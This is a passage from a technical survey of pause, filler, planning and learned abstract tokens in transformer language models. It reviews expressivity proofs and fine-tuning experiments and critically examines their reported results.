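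The model without dots failed at 12 items, but Pfau and colleagues' evidence doesn't show that a single pass can't solve the problem. They cite a theoretical estimate that even a transformer with 10 million parameters might solve lists of up to 10,000 items, though they consider it unrealistically loose because it ignores how hard such a solution would be to learn. On that reasoning, the gap between 66 and 100 per cent reflects what the model learns in training, and showing that the architecture can't solve the problem would require a proof.

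### More operations than tokens

Goyal and colleagues give a theorem about when a transformer has too few token positions for a task. They consider a task that requires N separate operations, each on two of the L input tokens, and then a step that combines the results. They assume each position can carry out only one operation per layer. A two-layer transformer needs its second layer for the combining step, so it can carry out at most L of the operations. If N is larger than L, adding N − L pause tokens provides the missing positions.

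One example is a multiple-choice question in which the model compares every possible answer with every piece of evidence. With 5 answers and 4 pieces of evidence, each counted as one token, there are 20 comparisons but only 9 positions, so the model needs 11 pause tokens.

Pauses stop helping once N exceeds a second number, K, which depends on the size of the model. Each position carries out a different operation, and the attention module needs enough parameters to specify which two tokens each one uses. Goyal and colleagues put the requirement at about 2K log K parameters for K operations. In short:

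- without pauses, the model can handle tasks with N ≤ L;
- with N − L pauses, it can handle tasks with L ≤ N ≤ K.

A large model can specify far more operations than it can carry out at the positions in a short prompt. Pause tokens add positions where it can use this spare capacity, though a small model may have little of it.

The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that each position carries out one operation, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's defense is that selecting two tokens takes two attention heads (the units that each run their own search over the text), so a fixed number of heads can select only a fixed number of pairs. But the paper's larger model has 32 heads, and its vectors have room for more than one result. If each position could carry out three operations, 9 positions would be enough for 27 comparisons and the example would need no pauses. The theorem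 is a good reason to expect pauses to help beyond some threshold, but it can't be used to locate that threshold in a real model.

### Comparing transformers with circuits

In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade avoid assuming how many operations a position can perform. They compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that turn a string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Two classes of problem matter here:

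- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when the depth stays constant as the input grows and the size grows no faster than some polynomial (n², n³ and so on, for an input of n bits). Each AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ is defined in the same way but also allows threshold gates, which output 1 if the number of 1s among their inputs exceeds a set value.

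Threshold gates make it possible to count. The standard example is parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones. AC⁰ circuits can't compute it, but two layers of threshold gates can. In the first layer, gate j tests whether the string contains at least j ones. For the string 10110, which has three, the five gates output 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The second layer adds these outputs with alternating signs, and the result, 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, means the number of ones is odd.

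A transformer resembles these circuits because it processes all positions in parallel and its number of layers doesn't grow with the text. London and Kanade fix the numbers of layers and attention heads while the text length n grows. The length of each vector can grow in proportion to log n, which is enough to tell n positions apart. At first, they allow only a constant number of bits for each number, round after every addition, and clip values that are too large. Under these assumptions, they prove that a transformer without pauses can solve only some of the problems in AC⁰, while one with polynomially many pauses can solve exactly the problems in AC⁰.

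The proof that pauses are enough constructs a transformer that imitates any given AC⁰ circuit. It assigns one pause to each gate and one to each connection between gates, and uses the position encodings (the vectors that mark each token's place in the text) to record the wiring. Each circuit layer takes two transformer layers. In the first, each connection's pause copies the value of the gate that feeds it. In the second, each gate's pause adds up the values from its connections and applies the gate's rule.

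The proof that pauses are necessary starts from the fact that a transformer without them has only n positions, so a circuit whose size is bounded by some fixed polynomial in n can simulate it. AC⁰ contains problems that need larger circuits, so the transformer can't solve them.

If the precision grows in proportion to log n bits instead of staying constant, attention can count, and a transformer with polynomially many pauses solves exactly the problems in TC⁰. London and Kanade couldn't prove that the pauses are necessary in this case. Doing so would require a proof that some problem in TC⁰ needs large circuits, and finding such proofs is a long-standing open problem in computer science. The word "strictly" in their title therefore applies only to constant precision.

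Even at constant precision, their proof that pauses are necessary allows the parameters for each text length to be unrelated to those for any other length. If a simple procedure has to generate the parameters, they prove a gap between transformers with and without pauses only when both have the same fixed depth. The number of pauses may then have to grow faster than any polynomial in the text length n, as 2 to the power (log n)ᶜ for some constant c. With c = 2 and base-2 logarithms, that would be about 10³⁰ pauses for a text of 1,000 tokens.

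Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that padding lets a transformer solve everything in TC⁰, a question Pfau and colleagues had left open. Their proof uses a different method, with one set of parameters for all text lengths, and gives each padding token one case to check. For example, the statement "there are positions i, j and k whose items add up to zero" has three variables, so n items need n³ padding tokens, one for every way of choosing the three positions. Attention then counts how many cases succeed, which determines whether a "there is" or "for all" statement is true. For 12 items, this construction would take 1,728 tokens. The pair method needs far fewer because attention searches for the third item.

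Merrill and Sabharwal assumed an idealised attention in which each head averages only the highest-scoring positions, whereas London and Kanade used ordinary attention. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that both results hold with either kind. Constant precision gives AC⁰ and growing precision gives TC⁰, as long as each vector has at least on the order of log n bits in total. Wider vectors don't increase what the model can compute.

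All these theorems assume that the padding can grow as any polynomial in the length of the text. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, even quadratic padding would be a million tokens, while Goyal and colleagues used 10 or 50 pauses. The theorems don't show whether so few pauses can help.

### Steps that depend on one another

London and Kanade also prove that pauses cannot substitute for layers. At constant precision, for any number of layers, there is a larger number with which a padded transformer can solve more problems. To see why, suppose a text describes a long series of rearrangements of five cups in a row, and the model must give their final order. A model that writes out its reasoning can state the new order after each rearrangement. Each step is then easy because it requires only the previous order and the next rearrangement.

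Padding can't supply this chain of steps. The dots can combine the first and second rearrangements, the third and fourth, and so on, all at once. But the model then has to keep combining the results in pairs, and each round takes more layers. A series of 1,024 rearrangements takes ten rounds, and doubling the number adds one more. A given model can track short series, but at some length it runs out of layers, and more dots don't help. This limit is a conjecture, because nobody has proved that problems of this kind lie outside TC⁰, though most computer scientists believe they do.

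Merrill and Sabharwal show that looping can supply the missing rounds. Padded transformers that repeat a block of layers about log n times can solve exactly the problems in TC¹, the class of threshold circuits whose depth may grow as log n. These problems include the cup problem and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Neither looping nor padding adds parameters.

| Transformer | Problems it can solve |
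|---|---|
| Fixed layers, polynomial padding, constant precision | AC⁰ |
| Fixed layers, polynomial padding, growing precision | TC⁰ |
| The same, with about (log n)ᵈ loops, d ≥ 1 | TCᵈ |
| Polynomially many tokens written by the model | P (everything that a computer can solve in polynomial time) |

The last row comes from earlier research that London and Kanade summarise. For some problems in P, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit of logic gates, nobody knows a way to combine the steps in parallel as one can with the cups. If no such way exists, then even padding and looping together cannot solve some problems that a model can solve by writing tokens and reading them back.

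*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) analyzes parity for transformers whose attention heads each look at a single position. If such a model writes useful intermediate tokens, it needs only about as many as there are bits. For 10110, it could write the running parity, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. A model that produces only dots would need a number that grows faster than any polynomial. This is consistent with the TC⁰ results, in which padded transformers do compute parity, because ordinary attention can count by averaging over many positions, while single-position heads can't.

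### What a model can express and what it learns

The proofs show only that suitable parameters exist, and for parity these can be hard to find by training. In a training experiment in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, adding dots did not help a transformer learn parity on longer strings. London and Kanade had the same difficulty at first. They trained a two-layer transformer on strings of 20 to 300 bits, and when only the final answer counted toward the loss, it did no better than chance at any length, with or without pauses.

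They then added hints to the training of the model with pauses, giving each pause a target equal to the output of the corresponding threshold gate (1, 1, 1, 0, 0 for the string 10110). With these hints, the model outperformed both an ordinary left-to-right model without pauses and a model whose positions could all attend to the whole string. The ordinary model's accuracy had fallen to chance by 100 bits, while the other model was nearly perfect up to 200 bits.

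The comparison with the left-to-right model is not quite fair, because London and Kanade had to give it a different hint. Only its last position can attend to the whole string, so they trained it on the running parity, a serial calculation that is ill suited to two layers. The comparison with the model that could attend to the whole string is a better guide, because that model had the same hints as the one with pauses. It suggests that most of the benefit came from positions that could attend to the whole string, and a smaller part from the extra workspace.

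The model probably needs hints because a loss on the final answer alone doesn't specify that a particular dot should add B and D. Until some dots hold useful sums, attending to them does little to improve the final answer, so the gradient does little to change what they compute. Written pair sums and threshold values provide a target at every position. They also break the problem into pieces that the positions can compute in parallel, which ordinary written reasoning seldom does. Pfau and colleagues conclude that a model trained on natural text would have to discover a parallel method from mostly serial examples.

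Goyal and colleagues' models did improve without such hints after pretraining with pauses at random places, so pauses can help without dense supervision. But the improved scores don't show that the models learned to calculate in parallel, and Goyal and colleagues left the mechanism to later research.

### Pauses as attention sinks

Another explanation is that pauses may act as attention sinks, which wouldn't require the model to compute anything at them. Because attention weights sum to one, each position must spread its full weight over the text even when nothing there is relevant. Language models tend to put much of this weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that the sink protects the model from over-mixing. Attention blends information from different positions in every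 layer, so the vectors gradually become more alike. Putting weight on a sink slows this down because the sink adds little to the blend.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) applies this idea to pauses. If pauses serve as extra sinks, the vectors of the real words stay distinct for longer, which may help the model answer better. Lee cites earlier findings that training with a dedicated placeholder token as a sink can improve performance.

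Lee proposes a second benefit, for pauses that come after the prompt. In a left-to-right model, later positions can take up and refine the information in an early token many times. Appended pauses provide such positions for the last prompt token, which otherwise has none before the answer begins. Lee sees support for this in Goyal and colleagues' finding that appended pauses mostly did better than prepended ones.

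That finding is weak support, because the computation account also predicts that appended pauses will do better in a left-to-right model. In addition, Goyal and colleagues' models could read the prompt in both directions, which removes most of the disadvantage that Lee describes. The sink explanation is a rival to the computation account, but this second proposal hardly is, because a pause that refines information from earlier tokens is performing extra computation.

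One way to test whether pauses are only sinks or hold intermediate results is to swap their stored keys and values with those from another question. If the pauses are only sinks, their contents should be nearly the same for every question, so the answer should not change. If they hold intermediate results, the swap should disturb the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports such swaps in large models given filler tokens, where the answers depended on what the filler positions held.

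A second test is to compare pauses placed before and after the question, in a model whose tokens can't attend to later ones. Pauses before the question can serve as attention sinks, but they can't compute anything from the question. If a model trained with pauses before the question improves as much as one trained with pauses after it, extra computation on the question isn't needed to explain the gain.

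The attention-sink and computation explanations also predict different numbers of useful pauses. If pauses serve as sinks, a few should provide nearly all of the benefit, and a harder problem shouldn't need many more, because a single sink can absorb a great deal of attention. The computation explanation predicts that the useful number will grow with the problem, since intermediate results take up space. In Pfau and colleagues' experiments, the model needed about half of its 184 dots for difficult lists and almost none for easy ones, which is hard to explain by sinks alone. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments on SQuAD, the first ten pauses brought most of the improvement, which either explanation could account for.

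## Planning tokens and other learned tokens that the model writes itself

Unlike pause tokens, planning tokens come in several kinds, and the model generates one of them before each reasoning step. *Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens* (Wang, Caccia and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and compared it with a version that uses the same tokens before every step, which roughly separates the effect of labelling the steps from the effect of adding positions. Labelling accounted for most of the improvement in a 7-billion-parameter model but almost none in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Researchers at IBM have since trained models to write a short sequence of learned tokens instead of reasoning in words.

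### Labelling the steps of a solution

Wang and colleagues start from problems that come with written solutions. They split each solution at its line breaks into steps r₁, …, r_S and give each step a label tᵢ from a small set. A separate label always precedes the final answer y. If x is the problem, fine-tuning maximises

log p(t₁, r₁, …, t_S, r_S, t_y, y | x).

The labels count toward the loss, unlike Goyal and colleagues' pause tokens, which are masked, because the model has to write the labels itself on new problems.

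Wang and colleagues tried three ways of assigning the labels. The simplest labels each step by its arithmetic operator (+, −, × or ÷), with two labels if the step contains two operators. However, the same step can get different labels, because one solution may double a number by adding it to itself and another by multiplying it by two. Many problems also involve no arithmetic.

The other two ways of labelling the steps group them by their vectors. A language model processes the whole problem and solution, and the researchers average its last-layer vectors over the tokens of each step. These vectors also reflect the earlier text, so the average represents the step in context. K-means, a standard clustering method, then sorts the averages into a chosen number of clusters, and each step's label is the index of the nearest cluster centre.

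SQ-VAE uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and learns to reconstruct it. The encoder turns a step's vector into one score per cluster, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the original vector from the weighted average of learned cluster centres. After training, the step's label is the cluster with the largest weight. Because the encoder can transform the vectors nonlinearly, SQ-VAE can find groups that K-means would miss.

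Each label consists of one or more tokens with their own learned embeddings. Before these come an equal number of prefix tokens, which are the same at every step. In one of the paper's examples, Chenny is 10, Alyana is 4 years younger than Chenny, and the question is how old Anne is if she is 2 years older than Alyana. With three tokens of each type and K-means labels, the annotated solution looks like this:

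| Prefix | Label | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 3 prefix tokens | 3 tokens for cluster 1 | Alyana is 10 − 4 = 6 years old. |
| The same 3 | 3 tokens for cluster 3 | So, Anne is 6 + 2 = 8 years old. |
| The same 3 | 3 tokens for the answer | The answer is: 8 |

All three labelling methods derive each training label from the finished step, but when the model solves a new problem, it has to predict the label before writing the step.

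A choice among five labels carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, so the labels in a four-step solution carry less than 10 bits. They also barely lengthen the serial path, which is already long because the model writes the solution in words. If the labels help, it is more likely because the model chooses the kind of step before writing the step's first word, or because learning to predict the labels helps during training.

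### Separating the labels from the extra positions

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion. For Llama 2 they used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. The tests were GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), AQUA (multiple-choice mathematics) and StrategyQA (questions that require several facts). Phi-1.5 took only the three mathematics tests. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

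| Tokens added | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 34.9 | 40.7 |
| Pauses | – | 34.5 | – |
| Identical tokens before every step | 17.6 | 35.5 | 42.2 |
| K-means labels | 17.7 | 37.1 | 43.4 |
| SQ-VAE labels | 17.8 | 37.8 | 43.9 |

For the 7B model, the identical tokens added 0.6 points and the SQ-VAE labels another 2.3, so the labels account for about four-fifths of the gain. For the 13B model, the two parts were nearly equal, at 1.5 and 1.7. For Phi-1.5, the identical tokens added 4.1 points and the labels only 0.2. (The paper's averages for Phi-1.5 are slightly off. Its scores without added tokens average 13.7, and those with K-means labels average 17.9, which is marginally better than SQ-VAE.)

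The missing StrategyQA scores don't explain why Phi-1.5 is different. On the three mathematics tests alone, identical tokens account for about a quarter of the 7B model's gain and half of the 13B model's. Wang and colleagues report that planning tokens raise scores on these tests by an average of 3.3 points across the three models. Identical tokens raise them by an average of 2.1 points, nearly two-thirds as much.

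The 2.1 points cannot be attributed to computation alone, because training also adjusts the embeddings of the identical tokens. These embeddings are new parameters, and every later position can attend to the tokens. Earlier work on prompt tuning had shown that a few learned vectors placed in a text can steer a model whose other parameters stay fixed. Wang and colleagues describe the identical tokens as an extended form of prompt tuning on top of ordinary fine-tuning. The tokens also mark where each step begins.

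The new parameters raise the trained share of Llama 2 7B only from 0.343 to 0.344 per cent. Prompt tuning alone reached 15.2 per cent on GSM8K, against 38.2 per cent for LoRA. A few learned vectors therefore can't replace fine-tuning, but they might still add a point or two to its score.

The comparison between identical tokens and labels has a similar weakness, since the six identical tokens need only six embeddings, while the version with labels needs 18 (three prefix tokens plus five labels of three tokens each). A better control would use the same 18 tokens but assign the labels to steps at random, which would keep the number of parameters and positions the same but remove the information the labels carry about each step. Wang and colleagues don't report such a run.

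Some of the better evidence that the labels' content matters is that some labels lowered scores. In the 13B model, the operator labels lowered the GSM8K score from 44.6 to 41.9, MATH from 7.2 to 4.6 and AQUA from 41.3 to 35.8, while SQ-VAE labels raised all three. If only the extra positions mattered, both sets of labels should have done about equally well.

The pauses lowered the 7B model's average by 0.4 points, consistent with the mixed results Goyal and colleagues got when they introduced pauses only in fine-tuning. Identical tokens spread through the solution gave slightly better results than no tokens. Kim and colleagues later found a similar difference between pauses after the prompt and pauses at the ends of reasoning steps.

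### How many clusters and how many tokens

Wang and colleagues varied the number of tokens before each step for Llama 2 7B on GSM8K. Half were prefix tokens and half were label tokens. The identical-token version always had the same total number of tokens.

| Tokens per step | Identical | Arithmetic | K-means | SQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.9 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 40.0 |
| 6 | 38.5 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.8 |
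| 10 | 38.3 | 38.5 | 38.1 | 38.2 |

With two tokens, SQ-VAE was 2.1 points ahead of identical tokens. With six it was 0.3 ahead, and with ten it was 0.1 behind. Wang and colleagues suspect that the longer text interferes with the model's reasoning.

The paper reports using six tokens in its main comparison, but the GSM8K score of 40.0 it gives there for SQ-VAE matches the run with two. The main comparison therefore seems to use whichever number of tokens gave each method its best test score. If every method had used six tokens, the labels would have made almost no difference on GSM8K.

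Varying the number of clusters gave the following GSM8K scores:

| Clusters | K-means | SQ-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.9 | 39.6 |
| 5 | 39.1 | 40.0 |
| 7 | 39.9 | 39.4 |
| 10 | 36.7 | 38.9 |

K-means and SQ-VAE both did worst or nearly worst with ten clusters, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sorting steps into such fine categories. With seven clusters, K-means roughly matched SQ-VAE's best result.

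Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 40 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the paper gives only one score per setting. AQUA has 254 test questions, so SQ-VAE's 3.5-point advantage over identical tokens with the 7B model is a difference of nine questions. The stronger evidence for the labels is that SQ-VAE beat identical tokens on all four tests with both sizes of Llama 2, and on two of the three tests with Phi-1.5.

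### What changes in the solutions

Planning tokens improved accuracy more on problems with long solutions, in both GSM8K and AQUA. On the GSM8K problems with the shortest solutions, they seemed to do slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The labels may help guide the model through a long solution. But longer solutions also contain more inserted tokens, so the extra computation could produce the same pattern.

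Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4 sort the 7B model's mistakes into five types, then checked the results by hand. Each cell shows the frequency in per cent, first under ordinary LoRA fine-tuning and then with SQ-VAE labels.

| Type of mistake | GSM8K | MATH | AQUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the question | 4.1 → 4.1 | 21.0 → 23.5 | 8.3 → 8.7 |
| Computation | 8.0 → 6.1 | 8.1 → 5.0 | 12.6 → 9.4 |
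| Misusing information from the question | 34.5 → 33.0 | 27.3 → 24.7 | 25.6 → 23.2 |
| Misapplying mathematics | 0.2 → 0.5 | 20.3 → 18.2 | 2.8 → 2.0 |
| Wrong logic | 16.2 → 14.9 | 23.1 → 23.0 | 19.5 → 20.1 |

Only computation mistakes and misused information became less common on all three tests. If the labels worked as plans, one would expect them to reduce logic errors most, but those hardly changed on MATH and rose slightly on AQUA. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tokens either increase the model's capacity to compute or contain information relevant to the computation. They compared the labels with ordinary fine-tuning, not with identical tokens, so the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

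They then measured how much attention each type of token receives in the 7B model. Compared with an ordinary token, K-means and SQ-VAE tokens received 1.6 to 1.8 times as much attention, operator labels about a third as much, and identical tokens about a fifth as much, so identical tokens don't look like attention sinks. Among the attention heads that respond most to planning tokens, one attended to the SQ-VAE labels throughout the solution, while in another the prefix tokens received attention only from prefix tokens.

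Attention is a poor measure of a label's usefulness. Operator labels received little attention, but the model using them still scored 39.5 on GSM8K, higher than with K-means labels in the main comparison. A more direct test would replace the labels with wrong ones while the model is solving a problem and see whether the solution changes. Wang and colleagues show only that the model writes each label about as often as SQ-VAE assigns it, which doesn't establish that the right label comes before the right step. Without the replacement test, we can't rule out that the benefit comes entirely from learning to predict labels in training.

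### Replacing the written steps

Planning tokens make the text longer because each is added before a step written in words, but later researchers used learned tokens to shorten the text. *Token Assorted* (2025) replaces the beginning of the written reasoning with tokens from a learned vocabulary, one for every 16 tokens of text in its main illustration, and leaves the rest in words. *CIRF* (2026) divides the whole solution into reusable units, and the model writes a token for each unit and its result before giving the answer. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) also replaces the whole solution, and adds a separate decoder to translate the tokens back into readable steps.

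In all three methods, the tokens stand for particular stretches of written reasoning. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) dropped this requirement in *Thinking Without Words*. Their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds 64 tokens named only by letters to an existing model's vocabulary. The model writes up to 128 of them before its answer and may use them in any way that improves the answer. The tokens have no fixed translation, and Ramji and colleagues acknowledge in a later post that they don't yet have a way to monitor them in human terms.

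The new embeddings start out random, so the model has to learn to use the tokens. Ramji and colleagues begin with a warm-up that alternates between two phases.

In the first phase, each training text contains the prompt, a written chain of thought, a row of abstract tokens and the answer, in that order. The abstract tokens can attend to the written reasoning, but the answer can attend only to the prompt and the abstract tokens, so anything it gains from the reasoning has to pass through those tokens. The abstract tokens are random in the first round. In later rounds, the model writes them after reading the prompt and the reasoning.

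In the second phase, the model writes abstract tokens from the prompt alone, without the written reasoning and with all other tokens blocked. It then trains on the prompt, those tokens and the correct answer. Ramji and colleagues run both phases three times, using 600,000 examples in all.

They state the restriction in the first phase as an inequality. Let X be the prompt, C the written reasoning, Z the abstract tokens, H the model's vectors at their positions and Y the answer. Then

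I(C; Y | X, Z) ≤ I(C; H | X, Z),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The answer can't depend on the reasoning more than the vectors at the abstract positions do. The inequality treats the tokens Z as given, so it concerns the vectors and not the choice of tokens. In the first round, the tokens are random and reveal nothing about the reasoning, yet their positions can still store what the model has read there. At inference there is no written reasoning to read, and the model has to compute the contents of those vectors from the prompt.

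The choice of tokens can also matter, because each token is one of 64 and can carry 6 bits. A full row of 128 tokens can therefore carry 768 bits, far more than the labels in a planning-token solution. The model also writes the tokens one after another, which can lengthen the chain of sequential computation.

After the warm-up comes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out different rows of tokens. For each prompt, it writes several rows and answers, and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, grades each answer from 0 to 10. The grades become

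Aₖ = (Rₖ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive Aₖ more likely. If three attempts receive 4, 6 and 8, their values are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The grader judges qualities such as accuracy and clarity, but its instructions include no reference answer.

### Accuracy and length

Ramji and colleagues tested three main models. The table shows scores for the largest, Qwen3-8B, on MATH-500 (500 of the MATH problems), AlpacaEval (general instructions, scored by how often a response wins a comparison) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts). Brackets show the average number of tokens written, including the answer.

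| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason in words | 82.4 (1,205) | 52.4 (322) | 51.1 (527) |
| Pauses | 78.6 (142) | 46.7 (212) | 49.0 (173) |
| Answers without reasoning | 85.8 (394) | 54.9 (298) | 51.3 (331) |
| Stepwise internalisation | 88.6 (169) | 55.3 (245) | 52.7 (136) |
| Written reasoning | 89.8 (1,522) | 57.0 (460) | 54.8 (679) |
| Written reasoning, then reinforcement | 92.6 (1,671) | 58.4 (496) | 58.1 (735) |
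| Abstract tokens, reinforcement only | 82.0 (118) | 50.4 (229) | 49.0 (149) |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 88.0 (173) | 55.9 (251) | 53.7 (174) |
| Abstract tokens, both | 90.8 (144) | 60.8 (225) | 58.8 (171) |

On MATH-500, the full method scored 1.8 points (nine problems) below the best version with written reasoning while using 11.6 times fewer tokens. On the other two tests, it scored slightly higher and used 2.2 and 4.3 times fewer tokens. With Qwen3-32B, a larger model, it scored 94.6 on MATH-500, compared with 95.0 for written reasoning. Without the warm-up, reinforcement learning left the 8B model no better than before training.

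The token savings are real, since the counts include the answer, but the model still does some of its reasoning in words. The paper's sample answers contain short calculations. For example, when asked for an altitude of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15, the model writes its abstract tokens and then an answer that uses Heron's formula to find an area of 84 and divides to get 12.

On harder problems, the model writes mostly ordinary text. On AIME'25, a set of difficult competition problems, it wrote 3,438 tokens on average, of which at most 128 could be abstract. It scored 24.4 per cent, while written reasoning scored 25.6 per cent with 9,343 tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 50.5 per cent with 174 tokens, while written reasoning scored 51.5 per cent with 1,382.

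Ramji and colleagues also switched off the Qwen models' built-in thinking mode. This allows a controlled comparison of training methods, but it doesn't show how the abstract tokens compare with the long written reasoning these models can produce at their best.

The abstract tokens are also not necessarily responsible for the accuracy. Stepwise internalisation, a method that gradually removes the written steps during training, leaves the model with no reasoning tokens. On MATH-500 it scored 88.6, against 88.0 for abstract tokens after the warm-up alone. It also scored higher with Qwen3-32B (90.6 against 90.2), but abstract tokens did better with the two smaller models, and on HotpotQA they did better with all four.

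The full method also has the advantage of reinforcement learning, which raised Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score by 2.8 points with both written reasoning and abstract tokens. It might also have improved a model that answers without reasoning tokens, but Ramji and colleagues didn't train one this way.

### Scrambling the abstract tokens

Ramji and colleagues tested whether the order of the tokens matters by shuffling the reasoning Qwen3-8B had written and having the model answer from the shuffled version. On MATH-500, accuracy with abstract tokens fell from 90.6 to 82.8 per cent. After the warm-up alone, it fell less, from 87.4 to 83.2. Shuffling the lines of the written reasoning lowered accuracy more, from 92.6 to 81.6. The same pattern appeared in the other two tests, and the researchers regard it as evidence that the model composes the tokens into meaningful sequences.

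The model is clearly sensitive to the order. But its score with shuffled tokens, 82.8, is 3 points lower than that of the model trained to answer without any reasoning. Part of the drop must come from the disturbance itself, because the model never saw such rows in training. Burtsev and colleagues' tests of memory tokens had the same problem.

Cutting the reasoning short has the same ambiguity, because it removes positions and information together. With only the first 32 abstract tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 84.6 per cent, while written reasoning cut to 32 tokens gave 80.9 per cent. The comparison favours the abstract tokens, because 32 tokens is at least a quarter of any sequence of abstract tokens but only a small fraction of a typical written solution.

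A more useful comparison varies the vocabulary size from 1 to 512 tokens. With a single token, the model can vary only how many times it writes that token, so the method is close to using pause tokens. On all three tests, performance rose with vocabulary size, then levelled off or fell slightly, and Ramji and colleagues chose 64 as the best size. This suggests that having different tokens to choose from helps, though a larger vocabulary also adds trainable embeddings.

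They also found that a few tokens become much more common than the rest during reinforcement learning, with a frequency distribution roughly like that of words in natural languages. They take this as a sign that the model reuses tokens for recurring concepts. Frequencies alone are weak evidence for that, because even random typing produces a similar distribution of "words".

One untried test is to replace a row of tokens with one that the model wrote for a different question. The replacement would be typical of the model's own output but contain no choices made for the present problem. If accuracy stayed about the same, the particular tokens would matter little. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports a comparable experiment on four systems that reason about images through continuous vectors instead of tokens from a vocabulary. Replacing those vectors with uninformative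 ones left accuracy largely intact.

*Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) found the opposite for a text model with 3 billion parameters that also used continuous vectors. Replacing these vectors with plain pause tokens in both training and testing lowered accuracy by 11.3 per cent. Because the model was retrained with the pause tokens, unfamiliar input can't explain the drop, though it might when tokens are shuffled.

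## Letting the model decide when to pause

In the pause methods described so far, an experimenter fixes the number and place of the pauses without checking which words are difficult for the model. Two methods from 2025 use the model's predictions instead. *Learning to Insert [PAUSE] Tokens for Better Reasoning* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) puts pauses before the words to which the model gives the lowest probability. *Catch Your Breath* (Galashov, Jones and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to output "don't know" until it is ready to answer. Both papers report better results than with ordinary pauses. But neither method, as tested, gives the model more computation on hard words than on easy ones after training. The first apparently uses no pauses at that stage, and the second inserts the maximum number after every word.

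### Pauses before improbable tokens

Kim, Kim and Thorne use their method, Dynamic Inserting Tokens Training (DIT), only in fine-tuning. The model processes each training question together with its correct solution and assigns a probability to each token of the solution. DIT inserts one pause before each of the five least probable tokens, and the model trains on the altered text. In an illustration from the published version, the solution begins "Natalia sold 48/2 =", and pauses go before "48/2" and after the equals sign.

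Kim, Kim and Thorne mask the loss as Goyal and colleagues did, so the model learns to predict the difficult token from the pause instead of the word before it.

Finding the positions takes an extra forward pass at every training step. A backward pass, which computes the gradients, usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so DIT increases training compute by roughly a third.

Kim, Kim and Thorne fine-tuned Microsoft's Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) and Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion). They tested the models on GSM8K, AQUA and MBPP, a set of short Python tasks in which a program has to pass three tests. For comparison, they tried five pauses at random places in the solution, five pauses between the question and the solution, and a pause after every word. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

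| Model and test | No pauses | Random | Before the solution | After every word | DIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, GSM8K | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 39.0 | 56.3 |
| Phi-2, AQUA | 40.2 | 32.0 | 41.4 | 17.0 | 43.4 |
| Phi-2, MBPP | 14.0 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 5.4 | 17.4 |
| Phi-3 Mini, GSM8K | 78.8 | 75.4 | 79.5 | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| Phi-3 Mini, AQUA | 62.5 | 48.0 | 63.2 | 19.8 | 62.8 |
| Phi-3 Mini, MBPP | 32.2 | 17.0 | 29.6 | 22.4 | 32.2 |
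| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 65.0 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 64.1 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, AQUA | 70.7 | 54.9 | 72.2 | 19.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | 12.6 | 9.4 | 11.0 | 9.2 | 14.0 |

DIT beat ordinary fine-tuning in six of the nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. Most of the gain came from Phi-2, which improved by 3.2 to 4.7 points on each test. The other two models gained about 0.4 points on average. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so Phi-2's 4.7-point gain there is about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference and is probably real. Its 3.4-point gain on MBPP is only 17 programs out of 500. The paper gives one score per setting. Kim, Kim and Thorne note that DIT also got some questions wrong that the ordinary model had answered correctly.

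Placing the same number of pauses at random did much worse than DIT, and with Phi-2 it produced no working programs. However, the paper's printed examples show random pauses inside words, splitting "should" into "sho" and "uld" and "option" into "optio" and "n". Common words like these are normally single tokens, so the model with random pauses was probably also learning from text cut into unfamiliar fragments, which could do a lot of harm by itself, especially in code.

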